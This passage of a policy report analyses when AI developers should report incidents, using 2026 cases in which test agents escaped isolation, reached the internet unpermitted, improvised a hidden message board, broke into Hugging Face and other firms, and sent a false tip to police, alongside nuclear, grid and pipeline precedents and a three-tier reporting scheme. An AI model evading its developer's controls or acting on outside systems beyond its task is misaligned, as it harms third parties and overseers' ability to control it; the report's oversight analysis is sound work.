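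A more serious problem for the incidents of 2026 is that Ortega's regime covers only models released to the public, although he notes that companies could write similar safety cases for internal use. Most of the agents that broke out in 2026 did so during testing. If his regime had covered testing, it might have produced the earliest warning of any proposal discussed here. OpenAI would presumably have claimed in its safety case that its test agents couldn't reach the open internet without permission. Its staff saw agents do exactly that in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

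Ortega defends his trigger by pointing to other dangerous industries, which require reports of precursors as well as disasters. In 2024 an American nuclear plant reported that a secondary containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Biology laboratories must report a genetically engineered organism that escapes containment even if nobody falls ill, and airlines must report a fire in flight. These examples support reporting precursors, but they give less support to his particular trigger, because staff in each case check the event against a regulator's list and do not have to judge whether an argument has become weaker.

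A developer could get most of the benefit by using its safety case to write a list of incidents that trigger an immediate report. If the safety case depends on agents being unable to reach the internet, then "an agent reached the internet" goes on the list, and the person on call at night doesn't need to read the safety case.

### The definitions in force, applied to the cases of 2026

The table applies three definitions to the main cases: California's, which New York and Illinois will largely share; the one in the EU's AI Act itself; and the federal agencies' definition of a control incident. The agencies' definition appeared after these events, but it is the only one written with runaway agents in mind. The judgements rest on published facts, and the EU column does not consider whether the act covers unreleased models.

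| Case | California's "critical safety incident" | The EU's "serious incident" | The US agencies' "control incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Arguable. Nobody was hurt, but the agents got round OpenAI's isolation, which might fall under the deception clause | Arguable. The intrusion may have harmed property or breached data-protection duties | Met. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face |
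| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | Not met. No injury and no known deception of OpenAI | Arguable, but weak. OpenAI found no access to patient records | Met. The agent's task was to find spending figures, not to enter internal files |
| Anthropic models' four break-ins | Not met. No injury, and a set-up mistake gave the models internet access | Arguable. One model reached production data, and 15 systems ran another's malicious package | Arguable. The tests called for hacking, but not of these targets |
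| Anthropic models and US visa forms | Not met. No injury and no known deception of Anthropic | Not met. The department processed none of the forms | Arguable. Nobody told the model to use the real site, but the action may not be "significant" |
| Anthropic model and the Philadelphia police | Not met. The false tip could have deceived the police, not Anthropic | Not met. A spam filter stopped the tip | Arguable. Nothing prohibited submitting forms, though a ban may have been implicit |
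| Google's Gemini and three companies | Not met. No known injury or deception of Google | Arguable. It depends on what the intrusions did | Arguable. It depends on what the test told the model to do |

No case clearly meets either legal definition. The voluntary definition fits the cases better, partly because it covers breaches of "explicit or implicit policies". This wording matters in the Philadelphia case, where the model broke no explicit instruction by submitting the form. But a company could still dispute whether four of the six cases count, mostly because of the words "significant" and "uninstructed".

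Fischer and Presta are therefore right that no breakout has clearly met the bar in the state laws. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed by leading developers caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. But the remaining clause, on deception, requires no actual harm, and a prosecutor could plausibly apply it to Hugging Face.

The prosecutor would first have to show that the agents used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI. Improvising a hidden message board looks deceptive, but the agents may have just used whatever channel worked. The clause also exempts tests designed to elicit such behaviour. This probably wouldn't help OpenAI, because it designed its test to elicit hacking, not to find out whether agents would get round the company's own controls. The hardest part would be showing that the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.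 The prosecutor could argue that agents demonstrate this risk when they break out together and attack a real company. OpenAI could reply that the agents were looking for the answers to a test. Both arguments are reasonable, so the clause is too unclear for a duty that a company must act on quickly.

### Whether the EU definition covers Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face did not obviously lead to any of the results that the act lists. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) nevertheless concludes that OpenAI had to report it, though future incidents may fall outside the act. The act's text gives this conclusion some support. An incident need only lead to a listed result "directly or indirectly", and one such result is a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. If the customer content that Hugging Face mentioned in its later findings included Europeans'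 personal data, the intrusion might qualify as such a breach. Taking over production systems is also arguably serious harm to property. The Commission's non-binding guidelines also support the conclusion that the attack was reportable.

The case for coverage looks slightly stronger, but it depends on details of the damage that the victim was still working out two weeks after the attack. OpenAI could hardly have known those details on the day it recognised its own part in the attack.

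European regulators may never decide whether the incidents were reportable. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays press reports, reports that the AI Office sent both companies requests for information, a milder step than the investigation that Fischer and Presta describe. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Those subjects fall under duties in the act other than incident reporting, so the office could find fault with the companies' precautions without deciding that question.

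The companies also made the question less pressing by reporting voluntarily. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* quotes Commission officials as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic both told them about the summer's incidents before going public. A company that wanted to keep quiet would have had a fair legal argument for not reporting.

### How the power grid set its trigger too high

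A strict reporting trigger can leave regulators with no reports. Under the American electricity standard in force until the end of 2020, a utility had to report a cyberattack only if it had compromised or disrupted a task needed to keep the grid reliable. Utilities reported no such incidents in 2015 or 2016.

The count of zero did not mean that nobody was attacking, as other government records from 2016 show. The Department of Energy, which collects separate reports of grid disturbances, received four about actual or suspected cyberattacks that year. The Department of Homeland Security's team for industrial computer systems responded to 59 cyber incidents in the energy sector. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the energy sector includes oil and gas, and many of the 59 incidents probably didn't involve the grid's controls.

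The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the grid's reliability standards, attributed the gap to the reporting trigger. In Order 848, issued in 2018, it directed the industry's standards body to extend reporting to attacks that compromise, or attempt to compromise, the electronic perimeter around important grid systems. The revised standard, CIP-008-6, took effect in 2021. Utilities must now report a compromise within one hour of determining that it occurred, even if the grid keeps running normally. They have until the end of the next day to report an attempt.

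For AI developers, the equivalent is the barriers that keep a test agent off the internet and out of other people's systems. California's definition resembles the grid's old trigger because it mostly doesn't cover a broken barrier until someone is hurt.

The new grid standard also shows how hard it is to include attempts. Computers connected to the internet receive automated probes constantly, and a utility that reported each one would overwhelm the authorities with reports. CIP-008-6 leaves each utility to write its own criteria for what counts as an attempt. This keeps the number of reports down, but two utilities can treat the same event differently. The counts from 2015 and 2016 are evidence of what the old trigger missed, but they don't show how useful the additional reports have been.

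### Test environments and near misses

Developers run tests to find out what goes wrong, so there is a good argument for leaving contained failures out of any reporting duty. If every strange action in a test were reportable, companies would send thousands of reports about behavior the tests were meant to bring out, and some might test less as a result.

The argument is much weaker when the agent has broken one of the barriers that made the test safe. OpenAI's agents harmed no outside party when they turned an internal service into a message board, but anyone who knew of it would have had grounds to ask what they might do next. The rule for biology laboratories sensibly treats work with a dangerous organism inside its container as ordinary research but requires a report if it spills, even if the room's outer door stayed shut. Similarly, NIST, NSA and CISA's definition of a control incident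 applies whether or not the agent affected an outside party.

When AI agents get past a developer's internal barrier, the developer rarely needs to report it immediately. It owns the systems and can stop the agents itself, so officials can do little to help in the first hours. A report within days is enough, unless the developer can't confirm that it has regained control.

People use "near miss" in two ways, which lead to different reports. Under a law based on harm, the Philadelphia tip was a near miss, because the spam filter stopped it before it misled anyone. Under the agencies' definition, a near miss would be an agent that tried to reach a police website and was blocked. Under that definition, the tip would be a control incident if it was significant enough, because it had already left Anthropic's control. A rule that requires near-miss reports has to specify which meaning it uses.

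Blocked attempts are worth collecting because they reveal weak points without the harm of a successful attempt. Companies that follow the federal practices should already have the evidence, since, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, those practices tell developers investigating an incident to preserve the actions and requests that their systems rejected. But officials can learn almost nothing from a single blocked attempt, and requiring a report for each one would reward the developer with the worst monitoring, which would have the fewest to send. Regular totals with a few detailed examples would be more useful. But a near miss that exposes a flaw in software other companies use calls for a prompt warning to them.

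### Misbehaviour provoked on purpose

Evaluators often try to make a model misbehave. They may tell it that it will be switched off and give it a way to copy itself elsewhere, to see whether it tries. Without a reporting exemption for such tests, like California's, the developers who looked hardest for dangerous behaviour would appear to have the most dangerous models, and might look less hard.

A blanket exemption for tests would be too generous, though, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, as were most of Anthropic's. A company could say it had provoked the behaviour in every case. The exemption should therefore cover only behaviour that the evaluators set out to provoke, inside the environment they built for it. A company would not have to report an agent that attacked a dummy bank during a test, but it would if the agent attacked a real bank, whatever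 the purpose of the test.

Provoked misbehaviour can still be alarming evidence of what a model can do. If testers find that a model can disable its own monitoring, the authorities may want to know before the company releases it. A report within days is soon enough for that, provided the developer and the government have agreed in advance which results are serious enough to report.

### Malicious prompts and misuse by customers

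The federal agencies don't count actions caused by a malicious prompt as control incidents. This is reasonable, because they want to study how agents depart from their instructions on their own. An agent that obeys a hidden command has a different fault and needs a different fix.

The distinction may matter less to victims. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of the security company Mitiga, calls the exclusion a blind spot. His company has a commercial interest in security problems, but the objection is sound for an immediate report, because an organisation with an agent in its database has to change the same passwords whoever gave the order.

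A practical difficulty matters more than fairness to victims. On the first day, the developer often doesn't know whether an attacker planted a command. Finding out may require someone to read everything the agent read, including web pages that have since changed. If the duty excluded incidents caused by malicious prompts, a developer could put off its first report until it had established the cause, and an initial report is supposed to avoid that delay. The trigger should therefore not depend on the cause, which the developer should record in the follow-up report.

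The same reasoning doesn't extend to all misuse by customers. Large AI services have so many users that reporting each one who writes a phishing email or tries to obtain dangerous instructions would overwhelm any agency. It would also make the developer an informer on its own customers. Developers of open-weight models often couldn't comply because they lack usage logs.

But some misuse is as urgent as any breakout. In November 2025 Anthropic reported what *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) calls the largest cyberattack conducted using AI agents. Ortega's central example is also misuse, and Apollo Research gives another in which a developer finds someone using its model to help create a biological weapon. In both hypothetical cases the developer knows about a threat that the intended victims don't know about, which is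 also the reason for reporting a breakout. A duty to report immediately should cover misuse only if it appears to be part of a current attack on critical infrastructure or an attempt to cause mass casualties.

The remaining incidents belong in a periodic summary. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary national reporting hub whose forms would record whether an incident arose from the system itself or from intentional misuse. They also advised that the forms allow a lot of information but require very little. Both ideas suit a periodic summary, which would show whether a type of misuse was becoming more common without identifying each user.

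### A three-tier scheme

The scheme below was put together for this report from existing rules and proposals, and no government has adopted it. Its urgent tier covers the events listed in Moran's bill and the EU code of practice, plus attacks in progress, which were a concern of Ortega's. The middle tier treats attempts as the grid's rules do and uses the federal definition of a control incident. The periodic summary is modelled on the monthly return in Britain's rail rules.

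| When to report | What triggers the report | Cases of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At once | An agent gained unauthorised access to an outside system or ran code on it; model weights left the developer's control; the developer cannot confirm that it has stopped an agent acting outside its limits; a model probably contributed to a death or serious injury; someone appears to be using a model in a current attack on critical infrastructure or an attempt to cause mass casualties | OpenAI agents and Hugging Face; OpenAI agents and the four Australian organisations; Anthropic models' four break-ins; Gemini and three companies |
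| Within days | An agent broke a barrier inside the developer's own systems; an agent tried and failed to enter an outside system; an agent sent outsiders messages or forms that nobody intended; a test result or other evidence contradicts a safety claim on which testing or release depends | OpenAI agents' unauthorised internet access and improvised message board; the visa forms; the Philadelphia tip; the failed attack on the Department of Education's website, if a developer confirms that the agents were its own |
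| Periodic summary | Blocked attempts and other near misses; misbehaviour that evaluators provoked and contained; ordinary misuse by customers | OpenAI agents' contact with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, if they only viewed public pages |

The first tier applies to events in both testing and public use, whether the cause was the model, a hidden command or a set-up mistake. Staff do not have to decide whether the damage was serious. In each of the 2026 break-ins, the person on call would first have had to determine whether an agent had got into someone else's system. Staff can usually tell this from logs sooner than they can tell why it happened.

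This simplicity will lead to some urgent reports of trivial incidents. An agent that guesses the password of a hobbyist's webcam would be in the same tier as one that enters a government database. A threshold for the importance of the victim's system could exclude trivial cases, but the developer would then have to find out whose system it was before reporting. A few needless calls seem better than that delay, at least while such reports are few.

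The available figures suggest they are. The Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates the true number at more than 80. He says about half reached an outside party. That would be roughly 15 to 40 incidents in four months, or four to ten a month, and some of those would belong in the middle tier. Even ten a month is far below the 152 rail incidents in the month of TSA data that auditors checked. His tally is rough, though, and a legal duty would make companies look harder and find more. Agents are also spreading quickly, with hundreds of thousands of agent tools in use or available by early 2026, according to Matias and Zhang. The triggers would need to be reviewed if hundreds of reports started arriving.

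The Philadelphia tip is the hardest case to assign to a tier. It went to police investigating a murder, and if the spam filter hadn't caught it, detectives might have spent days looking for someone a model had invented. But only the police needed to act quickly, and a national AI authority could not have helped that night. The tiers therefore set only the deadline for telling the government. Whichever tier applies, the developer should tell any affected outsider at once. This rule would also have given the State Department prompt notice of the visa forms.

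A scheme that sorts incidents one by one can also miss a pattern. Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticise the EU's draft reporting guidance for high-risk AI systems because it assumes that each incident involves a single system and a single occurrence. They cite the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading systems reacted to one another and prices collapsed within minutes. The early signals at OpenAI were a slower example, and each alone would fall in the middle tier. A second breach by the same group of agents, or through the same weakness, should move the whole series into the urgent tier. At OpenAI, that would have happened when staff found the message board on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

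## How a deadline of hours can work when nobody knows what the model did

An AI developer can meet a deadline of hours if its first report only has to contain what staff already know, and if the company can easily withdraw the report when the alarm turns out to be false. American nuclear plants have reported incidents on these terms for decades. It is harder to decide when the countdown should start, because a developer may have an alarm on Tuesday, a strong suspicion on Wednesday and an explanation a month later, if ever.

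### Why the logs are ambiguous

A log might show that a test agent logged in to a server outside its test environment. Someone may have entered the wrong target address when setting up the test. The agent may have misread an instruction such as "check the latest figures". Or it may have recognised the test's limits and bypassed them. The log could show the same address, password and time in each case.

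The agent's written reasoning helps a little, though Anthropic concluded in 2026 that it had trusted such statements too much. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, because an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants discussed this difficulty at a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents, which drew more than 400 people. Ordinary monitoring of networks and logins can also miss an agent's unauthorised actions.

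Realistic tests make it harder to establish what the model did, because a transcript may read the same whether the agent visited a real website or a good copy of it. Staff have to check network addresses to tell the two apart, and sometimes have to ask the owner.

Investigators also have too many transcripts to read themselves. Anthropic's later search covered about 481 million, which would take one person over 900 years to read at one a minute without a break. Other models therefore do most of the first reading, and their mistakes add to the uncertainty. National Law Review notes that the October federal practices call for people to verify the key facts, and for cross-checks by models from a different family than the one under investigation.

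Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that when nobody can observe why a system made its decisions, an organisation may misjudge the scope of an incident and suspend far more than it needs to.

### Which moment should start the clock

In other industries, the reporting clock starts at points ranging from the first odd reading to a formal decision by a company's lawyers. A later start makes the first report more accurate but lets the company delay it more easily.

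The reporting clock for nuclear plants is one of the earliest to start. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidelines generally date discovery to when a technician sees a problem, even if an engineer or supervisor reviews it later. The railways' security rule similarly counts an employee's knowledge as the company's. An AI developer would struggle with such an early start, because its monitors may raise hundreds of false alarms for each real incident. It could also reduce its monitoring and so discover fewer incidents.

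The NRC makes an exception for conditions that went unrecognised for some time. Staff may need to evaluate such a condition to determine whether it is reportable. They should do this at a speed that matches the possible danger, and the plant should act once "significant doubts begin to arise". This approach suits AI logs rather well, because many of the incidents of 2026 were months old when somebody found them.

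The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) requires gas pipeline operators to give notice at the earliest practicable moment after discovery, and no later than one hour after "confirmed discovery". The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) did not include the one-hour limit. Congress called for the change in a law passed that year. In *Pipeline Safety* (2017), PHMSA, the federal pipeline regulator, said it expected quicker reports to benefit the public and the environment and to limit property damage. The Code of Federal Regulations sets the same one-hour limit for hazardous liquid pipelines.

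The Code of Federal Regulations defines "confirmed discovery" as the point when the operator can reasonably determine that a reportable event has occurred, "even if only based on a preliminary evaluation", so it can come before an investigation ends. An operator could still gain time by delaying the preliminary evaluation, but with a gas leak that would be reckless, because the operator's own pipe is losing gas next to somebody's house. An AI developer that has already stopped its agent is under less pressure to find out whose server the agent entered.

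Two European laws start their reporting deadlines when an organisation becomes aware of an incident. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives the organisation 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend this to 96 hours. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important sectors, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. European data protection authorities interpret awareness under the GDPR as a reasonable degree of certainty that personal data has been compromised, and they allow a short investigation first. An organisation could exploit this to delay the deadline by continuing to call its work a short investigation.

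The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), an American law, uses the similar standard of "reasonable belief". Organisations would have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing they had occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. The duty is not yet in force. CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). It would bind the organisation that suffers an attack, so a developer whose agent attacked someone else would usually have nothing to report.

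Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure* illustrates reasonable belief with a water utility whose control system starts communicating with the outside world. The cause could be a badly configured device, a curious researcher or the start of an attack. The utility can't wait for a full forensic investigation, but it must investigate enough to have some factual basis for its belief. The article also raises the question of who in the organisation has the authority to decide. A company could exploit this by leaving the decision to a lawyer who never hears the engineers' concerns.

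Under a related NRC rule on safety information, a plant can't avoid its duty to report by never "finding" the information significant, because its efforts to evaluate the information can show that the plant considered it significant. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that has five engineers reading logs all weekend already believes something may have happened.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to send an initial notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The 24-hour limit doesn't apply if a firm only later classifies the incident as major, in which case it has four hours from that point. Classification depends partly on how many clients the incident affected and how much data the firm lost, which an AI developer often can't count.

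The clock starts latest under the rules of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* lists among existing duties. A listed company has four business days to disclose a cyber incident after determining that it is material, which roughly means important to a reasonable investor. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, but it controls when it meets to decide. Materiality would also be a poor test for AI incidents, because a break-in that alarms a government department might make no difference to the investors of a very large developer.

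For AI, the best time to start the deadline is probably when an employee has looked at an alarm and can't rule out an event on the urgent list. The developer would then have 24 hours to send an initial report, unless it showed within that time that the alarm was false. OpenAI's internal rule for pausing an agent after a serious alert already works nearly the same way. To stop companies from leaving alarms unread, the reporting rule would also need a time limit for the first look, perhaps two hours for the most serious alarms. New York's deadline, as Governor Hochul described it, would start much later.

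### Nuclear operators report first and retract later

A nuclear plant has one, four or eight hours to telephone the NRC, depending on the event. It must call within an hour of declaring an emergency, but has eight hours to report a condition that could have stopped a safety system from working. For most of these events, the plant must also send a written report within 60 days of discovery. The regulations describe events in the present tense for the telephone call and the past tense for the written report, because the event is probably still going on when the operator calls.

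Whatever the state of its reactor, a nuclear plant must notify the NRC within four hours if it plans a news release about a safety matter or reports the matter to another government agency. AI regulators could easily adopt the same rule, because a developer that is drafting a public statement knows enough to send a short notice.

After the first call, the plant must immediately report any worsening, the results of its assessments, and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". Under that last duty, an operator who doesn't know why a valve opened has to say so promptly. This duty is the most useful one for AI, because a developer that doesn't know why its model did something might otherwise wait to report it.

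If the event turns out not to have been reportable, the plant calls again to retract the report and explain why. It can do this at any time, and most retractions follow an engineering or management review. NRC keeps the withdrawn notice in its database alongside the retraction, so a plant can't erase an embarrassing record by retracting it. The reasons also have to be sound, and the guidelines include a worked example of a retraction with inadequate reasons.

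The NRC publishes these notices, so a researcher could count how many the plants later retract. A reliable retraction rate would help anyone designing an AI rule, because it would show how often an experienced industry makes unnecessary calls when it has to report within hours.

Copying the nuclear system wouldn't produce the same results at first. Nuclear operators have decades of categorized events to compare with a new one, and the NRC's guidelines go through many borderline cases. AI developers have a few months of public incidents. A retracted report may also do more damage to an AI company's reputation. Few people outside the industry notice when a power station withdraws a report about a pump, but a report that an AI agent had escaped could lead the news for days, and its retraction probably wouldn't. It would make sense to keep initial AI reports confidential briefly, at least until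 the company has confirmed or withdrawn them.

Companies still have to make the call when officials are on site. The NRC found that some plant staff thought they didn't need to report an event because they had discussed it with the agency's resident inspector. The same confusion could easily arise at AI companies if government evaluators start working inside them, as one of the bills in Congress proposes.

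### Over-reporting, and first reports that were wrong

Nuclear regulators did end up with too many reports. NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) cut back reporting of events with little or no safety significance and lengthened deadlines to match when the commission needed the information. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry trade group, still petitioned in 2018 to change the immediate-notice rule, and in 2021 the commission told its staff to start work on a new one, according to NRC's *Event Report Guidelines for Immediate Notification Requirements for Operating Nuclear Power Reactors*.

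The commission took a long time to correct the excess, but it could do so without giving up fast reports of serious events. An AI rule should probably start with a short list and a planned review after a year or two, since regulators who begin with a long list may need decades to shorten it.

CISA has faced the same objection before receiving any compulsory reports under CIRCIA. Commenters feared that its proposed definition would flood the agency with reports of low-impact incidents, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA held further consultations in the spring. The fear is reasonable for a rule that could cover roughly 316,000 organisations, but it applies much less to the handful of companies that train frontier models.

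Companies sometimes also over-report when the reporting deadline starts late. After the SEC's rule took effect, some companies filed notices under the heading for material cyber incidents before deciding whether the incidents were material. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who then ran the SEC's corporation finance division, asked them to use a different heading for such notices because investors might otherwise misread them.

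The best-known false alarm at a water utility shows how a first report can get the cause wrong. In November 2011 a state intelligence centre in Illinois reported that someone using a Russian internet address had hacked a utility and burned out a pump. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security investigated and found no evidence of an intrusion. The login from Russia belonged to a contractor who had checked the system at the utility's request while on holiday there, five months before the pump failed. According to Kim Zetter's account in *Wired*, his username was next to the address in the log, but nobody had called him.

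The pump had failed, and the Russian address was in the log. The centre's mistake was to connect the two facts and report an attack. A notice that gave both facts and said nobody had yet identified the user would not have needed a retraction.

### When an uncertain alarm is worth reporting

A company that is unsure about an alarm can compare the cost of waiting with the cost of a needless report. It should report when

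*p × D > F*

Here *p* is the probability that the incident is real, *D* is the harm that delay would add if it is, and *F* is the cost of a false report. (Strictly, the company pays *F* only if the alarm is false, so the right-hand side should be (1 − *p*) × *F*. The difference is small when *p* is small.)

*D* covers only the harm from waiting until staff expect to learn more. If they expect to learn within an hour who owns a server, *D* is the harm from one hour's delay, and they should decide again when the hour is up. Officials can also use early notice without knowing the cause. According to MeriTalk, Jay Clayton said that after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, his task force told the company to help the affected organisations and patch their systems.

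An alarm is usually less likely to be real than people expect, because real incidents are rare. If 10 of 10,000 agent runs contain a real incident, a monitor might catch 9 of them and wrongly flag 1% of the other 9,990 runs, which is about 100. Only 9 of the company's roughly 109 alarms, or 8%, would then be real, even though the monitor seems excellent. Reporting every alarm would be worthwhile only if delay did at least about 12 times as much harm as a false report.

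If staff spend 20 minutes on each alarm and correctly dismiss 90 of the 100 false ones, they do about 36 hours of work and are left with 19 alarms, of which 9 are real. The probability that an alarm is real rises from 8% to 47%, so reporting is justified if delay is at least about twice as harmful as a false report. This is the main reason to start the clock after a person has looked at the alarm. The tenth incident never raised an alarm, so no reporting clock would have helped with it.

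Real incidents may be much rarer than in this example. Anthropic's July review found three in 141,006 test runs. A monitor that caught all three but wrongly flagged 1% of the other runs would have produced about 1,410 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 470 would have been real. Someone should read such alarms before any are sent to a government.

Apollo Research describes a similar trade-off as a narrow corridor between missed threats and unnecessary alarms. Some events leave more time to check than others. If someone may be copying a model's weights to an outside server, waiting could do so much harm that even an 8% chance justifies a call. Staff can reasonably take a day to check whether an agent sent a junk message through a web form.

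No one on call at two in the morning can estimate *p*, *D* and *F* accurately, so the rule is more useful beforehand, when a company or regulator decides which unexplained events staff should report straight away.

It also shows why companies will tend to report too late if the choice is theirs. Suppose an alarm has an 8% chance of being real, delay would cost the victim $1 million if it is, and a false report would cost the developer $20,000. The expected cost of delay is $80,000, so the developer should report. But if the developer expects to bear only $50,000 of the victim's loss, its expected cost of delay is $4,000, and silence looks cheaper. A regulator can change this by raising the cost of silence or lowering the cost of a false report. The Super Intelligence Force has reportedly urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to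 *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software vendor Emergent. If that protection also covers mistaken reports, it would lower *F*.

### One ambiguous alarm, hour by hour

In this invented example, a developer is testing an agent's hacking skills on a copy of a freight company's booking website, which a contractor built. At 10 p.m. on a Tuesday, a monitor alerts the engineer on call that the agent has logged in to a site whose address is not on the test's list.

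**At hour 1,** the engineer knows which model and run were involved, when the login happened, and that the site accepted the password. The agent viewed about 40 booking records. She has stopped that run and eleven similar ones. She doesn't know whether the site was the freight company's real one or the contractor's test copy. Both carry the company's name, and the contractor has moved copies to new addresses before without telling anyone. The contractor's office is closed until morning.

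She thinks there is perhaps a one-in-three chance that the site is real. If it is, a working password for it is now in the developer's logs, and she can't say who else has it. A call costs very little by comparison. The developer therefore phones the freight company, which can identify the site faster than anyone, and sends the authorities this:

> At 10 p.m. on Tuesday an AI agent in one of our security tests logged in to a booking site outside the test. We do not know whether the site is a test copy or belongs to the freight company named on it. The agent viewed about 40 records. We have stopped this run and eleven similar ones and called the freight company. We do not know how the agent got the password or whether other runs used it. We will call again by noon.

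The notice shouldn't claim that customers' data is safe, that the event was isolated, or that the developer has contained it. An agent may have access to several connected services, so stopping it on one machine may not end the activity. ExecutiveGov reports that the NIST workshop discussed this difficulty. The notice also shouldn't describe the event as a malfunction, an attack or an honest mistake by the model.

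At hour 5 the freight company's night staff confirm that the site is theirs. If they hadn't recognised the address, and the contractor had said in the morning that the site was a spare copy, the developer would have made a second call to retract the report, citing the contractor's confirmation.

**By hour 24,** the freight company has changed the password. Someone has checked the log by hand and found that the agent opened 212 records, so the developer sends a correction. The developer also knows that the test copy crashed four minutes before the agent went elsewhere, and that the contractor had left a real password in the copy's settings by mistake. It can't yet say whether the agent did the same in earlier tests.

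By hour 72, staff have searched 6,000 runs of the same test and found two more in which an agent reached the real site, though neither logged in. They now understand the mechanism well enough to warn the contractor's other clients, who may have real passwords in their own test copies. In its written reasoning, the agent called the site "the backup copy". The developer can quote this as evidence in the follow-up report but shouldn't present it as the explanation.

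By day 15, the developer has repeated the test 50 times with the copy switched off, and the agent left the test environment in 9 of those runs. The behaviour can therefore happen again, but nobody knows why it happened in those runs and not the others. In the full report, the developer can describe the missing network restriction, the stray password and the repairs, but should also admit that it can't tell whether the agent recognised the site as real. If the authorities insisted on a root cause by this date, the developer would probably have to guess.

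The table shows when the first report would have been due if each rule had applied to this event. It assumes that at hour 5 the developer became aware of the incident and formed a reasonable belief that it had occurred, that staff classified it as major at hour 20, and that the company's lawyers decided on day 10 that it was material.

| Rule | What starts the clock | First report due |
|---|---|---|
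| Pipelines, one hour | Confirmed discovery (hour 5) | Hour 6 |
| Nuclear, eight-hour notice | The event itself (hour 0) | Hour 8 |
| Rail security, 24 hours | Discovery by an employee (hour 0) | Hour 24 |
| DORA, four hours | Classification as major (hour 20) | Hour 24 |
| Suggested AI rule, 24 hours | A person can't rule the event out (hour 1) | Hour 25 |
| NIS2, 24-hour early warning | Awareness (hour 5) | Hour 29 |
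| GDPR and CIRCIA, 72 hours | Awareness or reasonable belief (hour 5) | Hour 77 |
| SEC, four business days | Determination of materiality (day 10) | Day 16 |

The one-hour pipeline limit produces an earlier deadline than the 24-hour rail limit here only because the freight company answered quickly. If its staff had taken three days to identify the site, the pipeline deadline would have been three days later, with no change to the rail deadline. A shorter time limit can therefore be more lenient if it starts later. When the clock starts may matter more than whether legislators give AI developers 24, 48 or 72 hours.

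PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* proposal, which preceded the 2017 rule, also included a sensible second step, a duty to revise or confirm the one-hour notice within 48 hours of confirmed discovery. In the invented case, such an update would have come after the developer corrected the number of records and shortly before it could warn the contractor's other clients. A fixed second deadline prevents a company from sending a vague first notice and then nothing more.

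### Whether reporting distracts the people responding

Developers can fairly object that the first hours are the worst time for paperwork. The engineer in the example has to stop runs and preserve logs, and filling out a government form takes time away from both. NRC tells plants that their first responsibility is to keep the reactor safe, and it allows some flexibility in reporting times so that calls don't interfere with running the plant. When it set the one-hour limit in 1983, it wanted to leave operators alone during the first few critical minutes.

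But the example's first notice is about a hundred words long. She could read it over the telephone in under a minute, and she would need to tell her own managers everything in it anyway. A company usually loses more time deciding whether to report than writing the report, as Mondaq observes about CIRCIA, but it can make most of those decisions in advance. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to set clear criteria for incidents and near misses beforehand, and to run drills that include reporting.

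Answering follow-up questions from officials distracts a plant's staff more than giving the first notice, and NRC can require the plant to keep a telephone line open continuously. NRC also wants the caller to understand the event, so the plant can't simply hand the job to a press officer. NRC therefore requires plants to keep enough knowledgeable people on each shift to report without interfering with the response. Frontier developers can afford that, though a small company that tests models for them might not be able to.

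Reporting forms also tend to get longer. MeriTalk reports that in November 2026 CISA introduced a longer questionnaire for cyber incidents, with more detailed questions about the attackers' techniques. The answers help the agency connect related attacks, but few companies will have them on the first night. An AI rule should fix the contents of the initial report in law and leave such questions for the follow-up.

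Several authorities may also want the same information at once. CIRCIA partly addresses this problem. According to National Law Review, a company may be exempt from reporting to CISA if it has already reported to another federal agency that shares information with CISA. A similar arrangement for AI incidents would let the engineer call the authorities once and then go back to her logs.

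## The named coordinator: what the post does and whether it works

In the freight-company example, one engineer stopped the runs, phoned the victim and notified the authorities. At a large developer, several people would share that work, and a coordinator would make sure each part got done. Rules for ports, medicines and computer networks already create such posts, but there seems to be no published study of whether they limit harm. Of the 2026 incidents, a coordinator could have saved the most time in Australia, if the company had let them send a notice before it finished investigating.

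### Calls in and reports out

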